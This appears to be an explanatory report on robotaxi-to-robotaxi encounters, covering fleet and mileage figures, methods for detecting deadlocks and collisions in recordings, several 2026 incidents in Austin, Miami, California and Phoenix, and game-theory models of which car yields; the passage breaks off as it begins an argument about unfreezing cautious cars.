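# Estimating how often self-driving cars cooperate, deadlock or collide when they meet

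## Self-driving cars that meet each other on the road

Self-driving cars are driven by software, with no person at the controls. For most of their history, they shared the street almost entirely with human drivers. Several companies now run hundreds or thousands of them, often in the same cities, so the cars increasingly meet one another. When two of them need the same piece of road at the same time, they may go through one after the other, stop and keep waiting for each other, or collide. The companies publish the miles their cars drive and the crashes they have, but neither figure shows how often each outcome occurs.

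### What does the driving

An *automated driving system* is the software and sensors that do the whole driving task without a human driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues place the system used by Waymo, the largest American operator, at level 4. A level 4 system drives without anyone standing by to take over, but only in the places and conditions its developer has approved.

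Textbooks usually divide the work of a self-driving car into four jobs. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates one or more paths that each object might follow over the next few seconds, with a probability for each path. Planning uses those predictions and the traffic rules to choose the car's own path and speed. Control converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second. When two self-driving cars meet, prediction and planning are hard to separate because each car's plan depends on a forecast of what the other will do.

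Some systems don't separate the four jobs. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, it relied on cameras and "end-to-end" AI, an approach that S&P Global's *Tesla's new robo-taxi service in Austin invites early customers* contrasts with Waymo's. In an end-to-end system, one trained network turns camera images into driving commands, and an outsider would have trouble finding any forecast of the other car inside it. Two self-driving cars at the same junction may therefore work quite differently.

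A *robotaxi* is a car with an automated driving system that carries passengers for hire. Some are ordinary models with extra sensors. Others, like those of Amazon's subsidiary Zoox, have no steering wheel or pedals. Business Standard describes Zoox's vehicles as having no front or back, so they drive equally well in both directions, which helps when one has to back out of a narrow street. A robotaxi may still have a safety driver, an employee at the wheel who can take over. Miles driven with a safety driver are weaker evidence of how the software behaves on its own.

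When a driverless car gets stuck, it can request *remote assistance* from staff in an operations centre, who look through the car's cameras. In the lighter form, staff answer a question or suggest a way round, and the software carries on driving. In the heavier form, they drive the car remotely. Kusano and colleagues describe Waymo's service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely", which leaves its staff with the lighter form. Tesla's remote operators can apparently also drive its cars, since Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that the method behind Tesla's safety figures covers collisions in which a remote operator was assisting the car or had taken control of it. Both forms take time, and an assistant at one company can't control the other company's car, which may be the one that needs to move.

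### Two cars on a narrow street

An *encounter* is an event in which two or more vehicles would need the same space at about the same time if none adjusted. For example, suppose two robotaxis enter a residential street from opposite ends, and parked cars along both kerbs leave room for only one vehicle between them. If neither robotaxi slowed, stopped or swerved, both would be in the middle of the street at about the same time. The condition "if none adjusted" matters because most encounters end so smoothly that a bystander would not notice them.

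The cars cooperate if, for example, the northern car pulls into a gap by a driveway, the southern car passes, and the northern car then continues, all within a stated time limit. They deadlock if they stop nose to nose and each waits for the other to back up. Robotaxis have already been in roughly this position in standoffs in Austin and Miami Beach. A collision is any physical contact, even a scraped mirror at walking pace, and could happen here if both cars pulled forward into the same gap.

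Self-driving cars from rival companies do meet on the road, and Tesla has published video of two such encounters. In one clip, which Infobae (2026) describes, a Tesla robotaxi stops completely in its lane while a Waymo car swings wide on a right turn and comes partly into that lane. In the other, shot at night, a Tesla brakes for a car from Avride, a smaller operator, that merges from the right and gets too close. The cars did not touch in either clip. Avride tests in Austin with a safety driver, so a human may have been steering its car. A bigger limitation is that Tesla chose the clips for a page promoting its safety record, so they can't be used to estimate how often such encounters end badly.

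### Why a second robot changes things

Two human drivers on that narrow street would probably work out who goes first in a couple of seconds. One might flash the headlights or wave, or they might look at each other until one visibly gives way. A robotaxi has no driver to give these signals, and it does not reliably respond to human gestures either. In *Are robotaxis finally here?*, NPR reporter Camila Domonoske describes how a Waymo she had called in Los Angeles stopped in the middle of an intersection and blocked a construction crew's truck. A worker in a reflective vest shouted and waved at the car to no effect, and it took about four minutes to get out of the way. That incident involved only one robotaxi, and several people nearby knew what they wanted it to do. When two robotaxis meet with no bystanders, there is nobody outside to signal to either car.

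Self-driving cars can still signal to each other by slowing early, creeping forward or switching on an indicator, which the other car's sensors can detect. Cars from the same company could in principle also exchange their plans by radio, while cars from rival companies would first need a common standard. Whether a car's software treats another car's half-metre creep as a sign that it is about to go or as noise depends on how the developers built and trained that software.

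Two cars that run the same software will behave more alike, which can help or hurt depending on the behaviour. Human drivers differ in patience and nerve, which helps break ties. Two copies of one program in mirror-image situations will tend to make the same choice, so that both yield or both go. This risk is easy to overstate, because real streets are hardly ever symmetrical. One car arrives half a second sooner, or has a gap beside it. If the program has a sound rule for such cases, two copies will do better than two cars running different software, since each can predict that the other will apply the same rule.

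Cars in the same fleet are alike, so a situation that fools one is likely to fool the next. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways after two incidents. In one of them, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone. Three human drivers might have made the same mistake, but with a fleet a repeated mistake is the first thing to expect.

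Self-driving cars may also mispredict each other's behavior. Developers train the prediction models largely on recorded traffic, where nearly every other vehicle has had a human driver. A model may have learned that a driver who has waited ten seconds usually loses patience and moves. A robotaxi doesn't get impatient, so that prediction could be wrong every time, and a car facing one could wait indefinitely for it to move.

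Some developers are trying to move beyond human driving data. The Chinese operator Pony AI said in a stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that pre-training gives its driving system basic skills, and that only reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards, here inside a simulator) takes it past the limits of human data. This is the company's own account of its product. Whether the method helps when two robotaxis meet depends on what drives the other cars in the simulator, and if they all imitate humans, the gap remains.

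### How many there are

Waymo has carried passengers without a driver in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. The company reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times its October 2026 fleet (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing a Semafor report with unnamed sources).

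Waymo's mileage is the most reliable number in the field. The company reports 271.3 million "rider-only" miles through the end of June 2026. The figures for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta add up to that total, so it appears to exclude miles in newer markets such as Miami and Nashville. The total was also half a year old by December. Waymo said in another statement that it drives over 4 million miles a week, and at that rate the total would have passed 350 million by the end of November.

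Tesla's mileage figures need more care. The company claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles on 22 July 2026, according to Fox Business's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, and a million by 3 September, according to Dow's (2026) *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. Its safety report then gave 3.1 million miles with no safety employee aboard, from 22 January to 18 October. Many outlets repeated a figure of 3.3 million, which came from the live counter on the same page. Tesla Mag found that counter at 3,639,495 on 25 October.

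On 2 December Tesla announced more than 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. The count grew by roughly 75,000 miles a day between 18 and 25 October, and would have had to grow by about 167,000 a day after that to reach 10 million by 2 December. Either a fast-growing fleet or a broader definition of "autonomous" might explain the increase, so the October figure is safer to use.

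Chinese totals have a similar problem. Baidu (2026) counts "autonomous kilometres" for its Apollo Go service, which can include kilometres with a safety driver at the wheel.

| Operator | Vehicles | Cities | Distance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 (October 2026) | 15 in the US (3 November 2026) | 271.3 million miles, driverless (to June 2026) | Stumpf; Los Angeles Times; Waymo |
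| Tesla | over 1,300, a partly crowd-sourced count (December 2026) | 6 with no employee aboard (October 2026) | 3.6 million miles, driverless (to 25 October 2026) | Kothari; Tesla Mag |
| Baidu Apollo Go | – | 30 worldwide (October 2026) | over 390 million km, about 242 million miles, "autonomous" (to 31 October 2026) | Baidu |
| Pony AI | 2,768 (30 September 2026) | target of 20 by the end of 2026 | – | Pony AI |
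| Zoox | about 100 (summer 2026) | 2 with public rides | – | Business Standard |

None of these columns measures encounters, and mileage is a poor proxy for them. A fleet of *n* cars has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 cars form 4,950 pairs and 200 cars form 19,900. Doubling the number of cars on the same streets therefore creates about four times as many chances for two of them to meet. If the cars moved at random, the number of meetings would be roughly proportional to the square of the fleet size divided by the area covered. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymos over about 860 square kilometres in San Francisco and more than 500 over about 900 in Phoenix. By this rough calculation, Waymos meet each other about six times as often in San Francisco, although Phoenix has the greater mileage. Real cars cluster downtown and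 around their depots, so the true ratio could be quite different.

Meetings between cars from different companies should be getting more common too. Waymo operates in all six cities where Tesla reports driverless miles and in both cities where Zoox carries the public. Often nobody will be aboard to notice a problem. Using state data for the third quarter, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger. If empty cars were spread evenly through traffic, both cars would be empty in nearly a quarter of meetings between two Waymos.

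### Two kinds of evidence, and the question

*Simulation* means running driving software in a computer model of streets and traffic. A researcher can send two virtual cars into the narrow street ten thousand times, shift one car's arrival by a tenth of a second on each run, and count how often they cooperate, deadlock or collide, without hurting anyone. The counts are only as reliable as the model. To simulate a Waymo meeting a Tesla, the researcher would want both companies' actual software, but the companies are competitors and have good reason to keep it secret. Substitute software may yield where the real software would not.

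*Field data* are sensor logs, video, crash reports and reports of human takeovers from real roads. They record real behaviour but are collected for other purposes. The California DMV, for instance, collects reports of "disengagements", occasions when a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or some other concern. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the state in the year to November 2025. The reports give the number of takeovers and miles driven, but not the number of meetings between automated cars, which is needed to calculate a rate per meeting. Crash reports omit deadlocks in which two cars block each other without touching. Closed test tracks use real vehicles in staged encounters, but the time needed to stage them limits their number.

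Both kinds of evidence must be used to estimate the probability of each outcome for a particular pairing under particular conditions. A *pairing* is the combination of driving systems and software versions that meet in an encounter. The conditions include the layout of the street, the light and weather, the speeds, and whether there is room to back up. A single average over all encounters would be easier to estimate but much less useful. In the United States, it would mostly reflect encounters between Waymos because there are so many of them, and a city about to admit a second operator would learn almost nothing from it about the new pairing.

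## Telling cooperation, deadlock and collision apart in a recording

Counting outcomes requires rules that a program can apply to a recording. A simulator or a car's log stores each vehicle's position, heading and speed several times a second, but usually not what an unfamiliar vehicle was waiting for. That makes deadlocks much harder to find than collisions, because a deadlocked car and a car at a red light both have a speed of zero.

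### Getting through

The program first has to find the encounters by working out what would have happened if no vehicle had adjusted. One way is to take each vehicle's position and speed just before it first braked or steered for the other, extend both paths, and check whether the vehicles would have overlapped. This test also catches every car that closes on the back of a queue. An analyst should count those separately, because cars in a single lane don't have to settle who goes first.

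In a cooperative outcome, no vehicles touch and the last one leaves the contested stretch before the time limit. A car that gives up and takes another street is harder to classify, because it has let the other car pass, which is often considerate, but has not driven through. A workable rule is to count the detour as getting through if the car continues towards its destination, and to label such cases so that a stricter analyst can reclassify them.

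### Who waits for whom

A *wait-for graph* has a dot for each car and an arrow from each car to any car it is waiting for. The idea comes from computing, where two programs can each hold a file that the other needs. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated driving systems. Its graph at time *t* is *G*ₜ = (*V*, *E*ₜ), where *V* is the set of cars and *E*ₜ is the set of arrows. A deadlock is a cycle in the graph, in which car 1 waits for car 2, car 2 waits for car 3, and so on until some car waits for car 1. With two cars, the cycle is A → B and B → A.

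A November 2024 video of four Waymos in San Francisco fits two different graphs, depending on what each car was waiting for. According to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, two of the Waymos were stuck behind an Amazon van. A third had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, and a fourth was stuck behind the third. If the two front Waymos were waiting for each other, they formed a cycle, with one car queuing behind each. But the first Waymo may have been waiting only for the van to leave, while the oncoming one was waiting for the first. In that case the arrows end at the van, there is no cycle, and all four cars can leave once the van does.

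Cars outside the cycle can still make it harder to break. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes how a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane in November 2026 and left a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, stuck between two Waymos. If one Waymo faced the Cybercab and the other was behind it, the rear car was outside the cycle but left the Cybercab no room to reverse.

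### A detector that works from motion

Cheng and colleagues built their detector for a tool that searches for deadlocks in a simulator. The detector treats the driving software as a black box and uses three steps to infer the arrows from the cars' movement.

1. It checks whether a car has stopped. The speed must stay below a small threshold, such as 0.01 metres per second, for a minimum time, which they set at five seconds.
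2. It goes back to the moments before the stop and predicts where that car and each other car were heading. For this it uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates position and velocity from past measurements and projects them forward. If two predicted paths overlap in both space and time, the detector assumes that the stopped car is waiting for the other and draws an arrow.
3. After doing this for every pair, it searches the graph for a cycle.

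In an example with invented numbers, car A drives north and car B drives east, both at 5 metres per second and 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. Each would reach it in three seconds, so the predicted paths overlap. Both brake and then stand still for five seconds. Each gets an arrow to the other, and the detector reports a deadlock. If B had been 60 metres away, it would have arrived nine seconds after A, and neither would have got an arrow.

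The second step is the weak one because it involves guessing why a car stopped from how it moved. Path overlap is mutual, so two cars that brake at the same moment for a pedestrian could get arrows to each other even if neither is waiting for the other. The detector can also miss real deadlocks. Suppose a car has been standing for half a minute when another pulls up nose to nose with it. The second car wasn't nearby in the seconds before the first one stopped, so the first car would probably get no arrow, and the detector would then find no cycle.

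The speed threshold of 0.01 metres per second can also miss a deadlock, because a car creeping at walking pace never counts as stopped. InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street* describes roughly 20 robotaxis from General Motors' Cruise unit creeping along with their hazard lights on, some of them facing each other. On a real road, small errors in measured position could also make a parked car appear to move faster than the threshold. Cheng and colleagues avoided such errors by taking exact positions from the simulator.

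Reviewers also watched the recordings that the detector had flagged as deadlocks. They confirmed 68% of them for Roach, a driving system trained by reinforcement learning, and 40% for OpenCDA, whose cars communicate with each other. A plain timer that flags any stuck car did worse, at 46% and 20%. The 68% and 40% match the averages over four road layouts, but the rates vary widely between layouts. At the same T-junction, the counts in the paper work out at 87% confirmed for Roach and 31% for OpenCDA. The detector's error rate therefore depends heavily on the software under test, so raw counts for two pairings can't be compared until people have checked a sample from each. These percentages also don't show how many deadlocks the detector missed, because the reviewers looked only at the ones it had flagged.

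A company can better tell these outcomes apart in recordings of its own cars if their software logs which object each car is yielding to. There may be little demand for this yet. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), industry practitioners who discussed the tool considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, though they thought the method might become more relevant where many automated vehicles drive together.

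### Stuck, but not deadlocked

Most blocked streets involve no cycle. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, reports that a Tesla driver came across 23 Waymos behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in the lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing. A timer could flag all 23 cars as stuck, but the arrows in the wait-for graph form a line that ends at the van, so this is an ordinary queue.

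A single stalled car isn't waiting for any other vehicle. Miami New Times reported that a Waymo reached the edge of its service area and stopped diagonally across a causeway on-ramp. The rider said they were trapped there for 45 minutes, and a tow truck eventually removed the car. A stall can also hold up other robotaxis. In San Francisco, several Waymos blocked traffic in both directions because one had trouble entering a garage, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*.

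In a fleet-wide outage, many cars stop for one shared reason. Waymo's cars request remote guidance when they reach a dead traffic light. When a whole section of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, these requests quickly overwhelmed the remote staff, as a Waymo attorney explained in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). The cars were waiting for the staff, not for each other. A program can look for this pattern by checking whether cars far apart stopped within the same few minutes. It is harder to tell why a small group stopped. The Miami Herald describes three Waymos in Atlanta that stood side by side at a flashing red light and blocked every lane in their direction. Cars in parallel lanes don't normally need each other's space, so this was probably not a deadlock, but video alone can't rule out that each car was waiting for another to go first.

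Livelock needs a different test because the cars keep moving. A program can compare how far each car has travelled with how far it has advanced along its route. To use invented numbers, a car that has driven 12 metres back and forth but advanced only one is making no real progress. The program must also check that the cars are responding to each other, for example that one reverses shortly after the other creeps forward. Without this check, it would count cases like the Waymo that circled eight times with a passenger aboard (Fortune, 2025), even though no other vehicle was involved.

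### How long is too long

The detector's five seconds is how long a car must stand before it counts as stopped, which is separate from the encounter's time limit, the time the cars have to sort things out. Two cars can form a cycle for eight seconds and then drive on, as people do at a four-way stop. Cheng and colleagues define a deadlock as a cycle at any single moment, so they relied on manual review to remove false alarms, including cases where the cars later moved off. For counting outcomes, it is better to wait for the time limit and call the encounter cooperative if every car has got through by then.

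Changing the limit can affect the result more than changing the software. The table shows 1,000 invented encounters without contact or human help.

| Time limit | Through in time | Not through in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 940 | 60 |
| 30 seconds | 985 | 15 |
| 2 minutes | 996 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 999 | 1 |

A company that raised its time limit for encounters from ten seconds to two minutes would cut its failure count by a factor of 15 without changing the software. The right limit also depends on the place. Twenty seconds is long at a stop sign but short on a narrow street where one car has to reverse past six parked ones. Analysts should therefore fix the limits before they look at the data and publish how long each encounter took so that others can apply their own limits. They also have to say when they start timing. A natural choice is the moment the first car would have entered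 the contested space if it had not slowed.

### Contact, and how hard

The program detects a collision by checking whether the outlines of two vehicles overlap. Position measurements from real cars are never exact, so it should confirm light contacts with video or a jolt in a car's motion-sensor data.

Collisions vary widely in severity. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that about 40% of the collisions involving Waymos in Phoenix changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour, which generally means dents and scratches. In the official crash data for June 2025 to May 2026, about 10.7% of Waymo's crashes involved any injury. If a software update turned ten deadlocks into ten touches at walking pace, the collision count would rise by ten, but nobody could tell whether the update had made things worse without knowing how severe those collisions were.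 A usable scale could have four levels, starting with a change of speed below one mile per hour and rising to harder contact without injury, injury, and serious injury or death.

An encounter that involves contact also has to count as a collision, whatever happens afterwards. In December 2025 three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco's North Beach, and Carscoops described a robot showdown in which the cars sat motionless. But Weedston (2025), in *Not the Waymo standoff*, reported that two of the cars appeared to have hit each other and gone into an emergency mode before the third arrived. If so, a detector that looked only for stationary cars would have misclassified a collision as a deadlock.

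### Four incidents from 2026

The first case is a 21-second video from Miami Beach, described by Miami New Times. Two Waymos stand motionless at an intersection near Fifth Street and Alton Road while traffic builds up behind one of them, until one of the Waymos turns right. The person filming thought both cars were trying to turn. If they were waiting for each other, the graph briefly had a cycle, and the right turn broke it.

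The clip doesn't show enough to tell whether the outcome was cooperative. The cars had already stopped when filming began, so the total wait is unknown. The date is also unknown. The turn may have been part of the car's original route or a detour. Remote staff may also have told the car to go, in which case the software did not resolve the encounter by itself. Waymo did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions.

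Accounts of the second case, on a narrow Austin street, disagree about which car reversed. According to World Journal's *誰會讓路？*, a Cybercab was stuck behind parked cars and a Waymo heading the same way had taken the middle of the road when a Zoox came towards them. The Zoox backed up little by little until a parked vehicle blocked it, while the Waymo kept advancing, although there seemed to be room to pass. 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street* dates the video to 25 October and also says that the Waymo went round the Cybercab before it met the Zoox. But in 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the Cybercab reverses to make way. It was probably the Zoox that reversed, because World Journal's account is more detailed and 610 KONA's partly supports it.

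The standoff that 凤凰网 calls a deadlock is better described as a livelock while the Zoox was backing up and the Waymo was following it. It could have become a deadlock once the Zoox ran out of room, if the Waymo then stopped too. Some commenters guessed that the Waymo had misidentified the front of the Zoox as its rear and responded as if it were following a car ahead. This is plausible because the Zoox looks much the same from both ends, but only Waymo's logs could confirm it. World Journal notes that the video stops before the cars get free, so the final outcome is undetermined.

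The third case has the longest reported wait. In May, a California driver, Emily Offenkrantz, posted a 91-second clip in which she said two Waymos had kept her at a traffic light for 50 minutes. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* (Wilson, 2026) reports that she had counted about ten light cycles and called 911. One Waymo then backed up and opened a gap, and a woman from the car behind guided her through it. Offenkrantz later said a concert had caused the line of cars behind her (Josan, 2026, *Glitched Waymos Trap California Woman in Hour-Long Traffic Nightmare*).

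We have only her word for the 50 minutes. Ten cycles in that time would mean five minutes per cycle, which is very long for a traffic light, so at least one of the two numbers is probably inaccurate. Even a five-minute wait would exceed most time limits, but a long wait isn't necessarily a deadlock. Nothing in the reports shows that the two Waymos were trying to move into the same space. They may have been waiting for each other or for remote staff, or both may have had a fault. Guessing Headlights' *Woman Trapped by Two Rogue Waymo Robotaxis for Nearly an Hour* says that they had reportedly cut her off, and a detector would need a recording of the seconds before they stopped. The bystander freed Offenkrantz's car, but none of the reports explains how the Waymos got away.

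In the fourth case, two robotaxis did touch. On 16 November, two Waymos were standing at an intersection in Phoenix when a vehicle hit at least one of them at high speed. According to Waymo's statement in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, a truck going over 80 mph on a 35 mph road pushed one Waymo into the next lane, where it hit the other. Waymo is the only source for that speed. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, which compares four local reports, notes that police had no estimate and cites a report that the person with life-threatening injuries was the driver of the speeding vehicle. ABC15's *Three hospitalized after SUV seen colliding with multiple Waymo vehicles in Phoenix* calls the vehicle an SUV and says it collided with "multiple" Waymos, so it may have hit both directly.

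Either way, the two Waymos were stopped in neighbouring lanes, and neither needed the other's space until something pushed one of them over. The crash belongs in a count of injuries, but it would badly distort a count of failed encounters. A similar crash happened in Tempe in January. A driver ran a red light and hit another car, and both cars then slid into two Waymos, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested*. A program that searches crash records for collisions involving two Waymos would find both events. To exclude them, it has to judge each car's path before any outside impact.

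### A decision tree

Analysts should count human help as a separate outcome, because a car that drives off after a support call moves just like one that solved the problem alone. In November, a Waymo in Phoenix got stuck at a police scene and left only after an officer contacted the company's support line (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*). A log of positions and speeds would show only that the car waited, backed up and took another street. To record the intervention, an analyst needs the operator's support logs or video with sound.

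Analysts ask the questions below in order and stop at the first one that yields an outcome. If the recording is too short or too poor to answer a question, the outcome is "undetermined". Analysts should also publish the number of undetermined cases, because a long blockage is more likely than a short one to outlast a video, and dropping these cases would make deadlocks look rarer than they are.

1. Setting aside outside impacts and cars that merely follow each other in a lane, would the vehicles have needed the same space at about the same time if none had adjusted? If not, this is **not an encounter**, and any contact goes into the general crash count.
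2. Did any of the vehicles touch before all of them got through? If so, it is a **collision**, with its severity grade.
3. Did a person help before the time limit, whether remotely, at the wheel, with a tow truck or by directing the cars from the street? If so, it is **unresolved: a human intervened**.
4. Did every vehicle get through within the limit, counting accepted detours? If so, it is a **cooperative outcome**.
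5. At the limit, were vehicles standing still in a closed circle of waiting? If so, it is a **deadlock**.
6. Were at least two vehicles still moving or adjusting in response to each other? If so, it is a **livelock**. If not, it is **blocked for another reason**, such as a stalled car, an outage or a queue.

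## What game theory says about who yields

When two robotaxis meet in a narrow street, each can go or wait, and the result depends on what the other does at the same time. *Game theory*, the mathematics of such choices, can explain why two cautious cars may both stand still and why a simple rule gets them moving. It also gives a reason to distrust counts of past encounters once the software changes. It can't give the probability that a Waymo and a Tesla will get stuck, because outsiders don't know how either company's software weighs delay against danger.

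### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the general form given in MathWorld's *Chicken Game*, each player prefers to persist if the other yields and to yield if the other persists, and both fare worst if neither yields. A road encounter differs from the classic game when both players yield. Two drivers who both swerve do fairly well, but two cars that both wait in a narrow street are stuck and lose time.

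The table below scores the four combinations, with Car A's score first in each cell. The numbers are invented, and they make a crash a thousand times as bad as one round of waiting.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −1000, −1000 | 1, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. This game has two obvious ones: A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields. Either counts as cooperation. But the table gives no reason to prefer one to the other, so each car could aim for the one in which it goes first.

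### Two cars that choose at random

There is a third equilibrium, in which both cars follow the same rule and go with probability *p*. If B goes with probability *p*, A's average scores are:

- for going, −1000*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 1001*p*
- for yielding, 0 × *p* − (1 − *p*) = *p* − 1

A has a reason to mix the two only if they score the same, since otherwise it would always pick the better one. Setting 1 − 1001*p* equal to *p* − 1 gives *p* = 2/1002, or about 0.002. The game is the same for B, so B uses the same probability. One round then ends as follows.

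| Result | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both go and crash | *p*² | about 4 in a million |
| One goes, one yields | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | 0.4% |
| Both yield and stand still | (1 − *p*)² | 99.6% |

Each car averages −0.998, barely better than two cars that never move. Even a car that always loses to an assertive opponent gets 0.

Real cars can try again after a standstill. If they repeat the round with the same *p* until at least one goes, they need about 251 rounds on average. About 1 encounter in 1,000 ends in a crash, because the tiny risk in each round adds up. With one-second rounds, 89% of these encounters would exceed a 30-second time limit, and 62% would last more than two minutes.

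Holding *p* fixed is a simplification. A standstill lowers each car's score by 1, and in a repeated game it also returns the cars to the same problem, with more waiting likely to follow. That makes going more attractive, so *p* rises. To find the new value, let *V* be a car's average score from the start of a round, so that a standstill is worth *V* − 1. Going and yielding must both be worth *V*, which gives 1001*p*² = 1 and *p* of about 0.032. The cars now need only about 16 rounds on average, but 1.6% of encounters end in a crash. With the same payoffs, that is 16 times the crash rate for cars that consider only the current round.

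These figures show how badly two sensible players can do when nothing distinguishes one from the other. They aren't forecasts for real cars, because driving software seldom chooses at random and a car that starts to go can usually still brake.

### Why a convention works

A *convention* is a shared rule that settles who goes first, such as "give way to the car on your right". If the other car follows this rule and yields, the car on the right scores 1 by going and −1 by yielding. If the car on the right goes, the other car scores 0 by yielding and −1000 by going. Neither car gains by breaking the rule. When both follow it, crashes and standstills disappear, and the average score rises from −0.998 to 0.5. The opposite rule would work just as well if both cars followed it.

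A shared random signal can also settle who goes first. Suppose the two cars agree by radio on a random number, and the northern car goes first if it is even. Each car goes first half the time, and neither would gain by disobeying once it knows the number. The choice is still random, but the cars share one random draw instead of each making their own. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. Traffic lights work roughly this way, as do protocols in which cars reserve their turns by radio.

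The rule does not settle every situation. When two cars meet head-on, neither is on the other's right. If four cars reach a four-way stop together, each has another on its right, so a strict reading of the rule makes all four wait. The cars' measurements may also conflict, for example if each car measures that it arrived first.

The payoff table shows how much of this disagreement a convention can survive. Going beats yielding only while the chance that the other car also goes is below 2/1002, the same threshold as before. If other cars wrongly took priority in 1 encounter out of 100, a car with the right of way would do better to yield. Other cars would then see it hesitate and have less reason to wait for it next time.

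A convention also enforces itself only if yielding is the best response to an aggressive opponent. *Social Learning for Sequential Driving Dilemmas* (2023) reports a simulated test of this at a junction without signals. The cars learned one cooperative and one selfish way of driving by trial and error, then met in pairs in all four combinations, with 1,000 runs of each. Where private and shared interests conflicted, the conflict was a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each car does better by driving selfishly, whatever the other does.

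One possible explanation is that two selfish cars did not crash every time, so a car facing an aggressive one did better on average by being aggressive too than by giving way. The result also depends on the penalty the researchers set for a crash, and their cars could see only their own road. If a real junction had payoffs like these, right of way would need outside enforcement.

### Approaching the junction step by step

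Cars watch each other and adjust as they approach, rather than making one blind choice. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) introduced a model of this process, called *sequential chicken*, in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* It covers two vehicles at an unsigned junction, or one vehicle and a pedestrian.

Camara, Cosar and colleagues set out the rules of the game in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*. Each road is a line of squares that leads to a shared crossing square. On every turn, both players choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two. Each turn of travel adds a time penalty, and a collision adds a separate penalty. The players have the same preferences and know it. They can't steer aside, and they can signal only through their positions.

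The solution works backwards from the crossing. Close to it, every pair of moves leads to a crash or a known order of passing, so the scores are known. One turn earlier, the four possible pairs of speeds lead to four positions with known values, which form a two-by-two table like the one above. Solving that table gives the value of the earlier position, and repeating this step leads back to the start.

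If one car is well ahead, the other has little reason to race it. The situation is harder when both are equally far from the crossing. Each car then chooses at random whether to slow down, with a probability that rises as they get closer. If only one slows, it breaks the tie and will probably go second. The cars can crash only if they stay level until the end. In a made-up example where they have a 50% chance of choosing different speeds on each of five turns, they would still be level after all five in about 3% of cases.

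Each of the small tables can have several equilibria, so the players also need a way to choose among them. Fox and colleagues' method first discards the equilibria that are worse for both players and, where possible, those that favour one of them. It then starts from an equal mixture of the rest and lets each player adjust to the other until their strategies settle. The method is meant to let two rational players reach the same answer without communicating, but it is itself a convention, and it would help a Waymo and a Zoox only if both companies used it. Other models avoid this problem. In level-k models, for example, each driver assumes that the other reasons one step less deeply.

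The model can't show how often two cars will deadlock, each waiting for the other, because its slowest speed is one square per turn. No car can stop, so every game ends with the cars passing or crashing. The model can still suggest how two cars break a tie as they approach.

Camara and colleagues tested the model on 18 university staff and students, who played in nine pairs on a grid marked on the floor. Each pair started ten squares from the crossing and played five games, choosing their moves with cards marked 1 and 2. About 11% of moves departed from optimal play. In the model's best fit to their moves, a crash was only as bad as two-thirds of a turn's delay. A crash here meant only bumping into a colleague in a laboratory, and in later virtual-reality tests with a simulated vehicle, people cared far more about avoiding contact. Since *p* depends directly on how bad a crash is for the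 players, payoffs from a harmless game can't be applied to a road.

### The argument that a careful car needs a threat

Fox and colleagues concluded that when the two sides can signal only through their positions, optimal play by both must include some chance of a collision. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, apply this to cars that always stop for pedestrians. Their argument has six steps.

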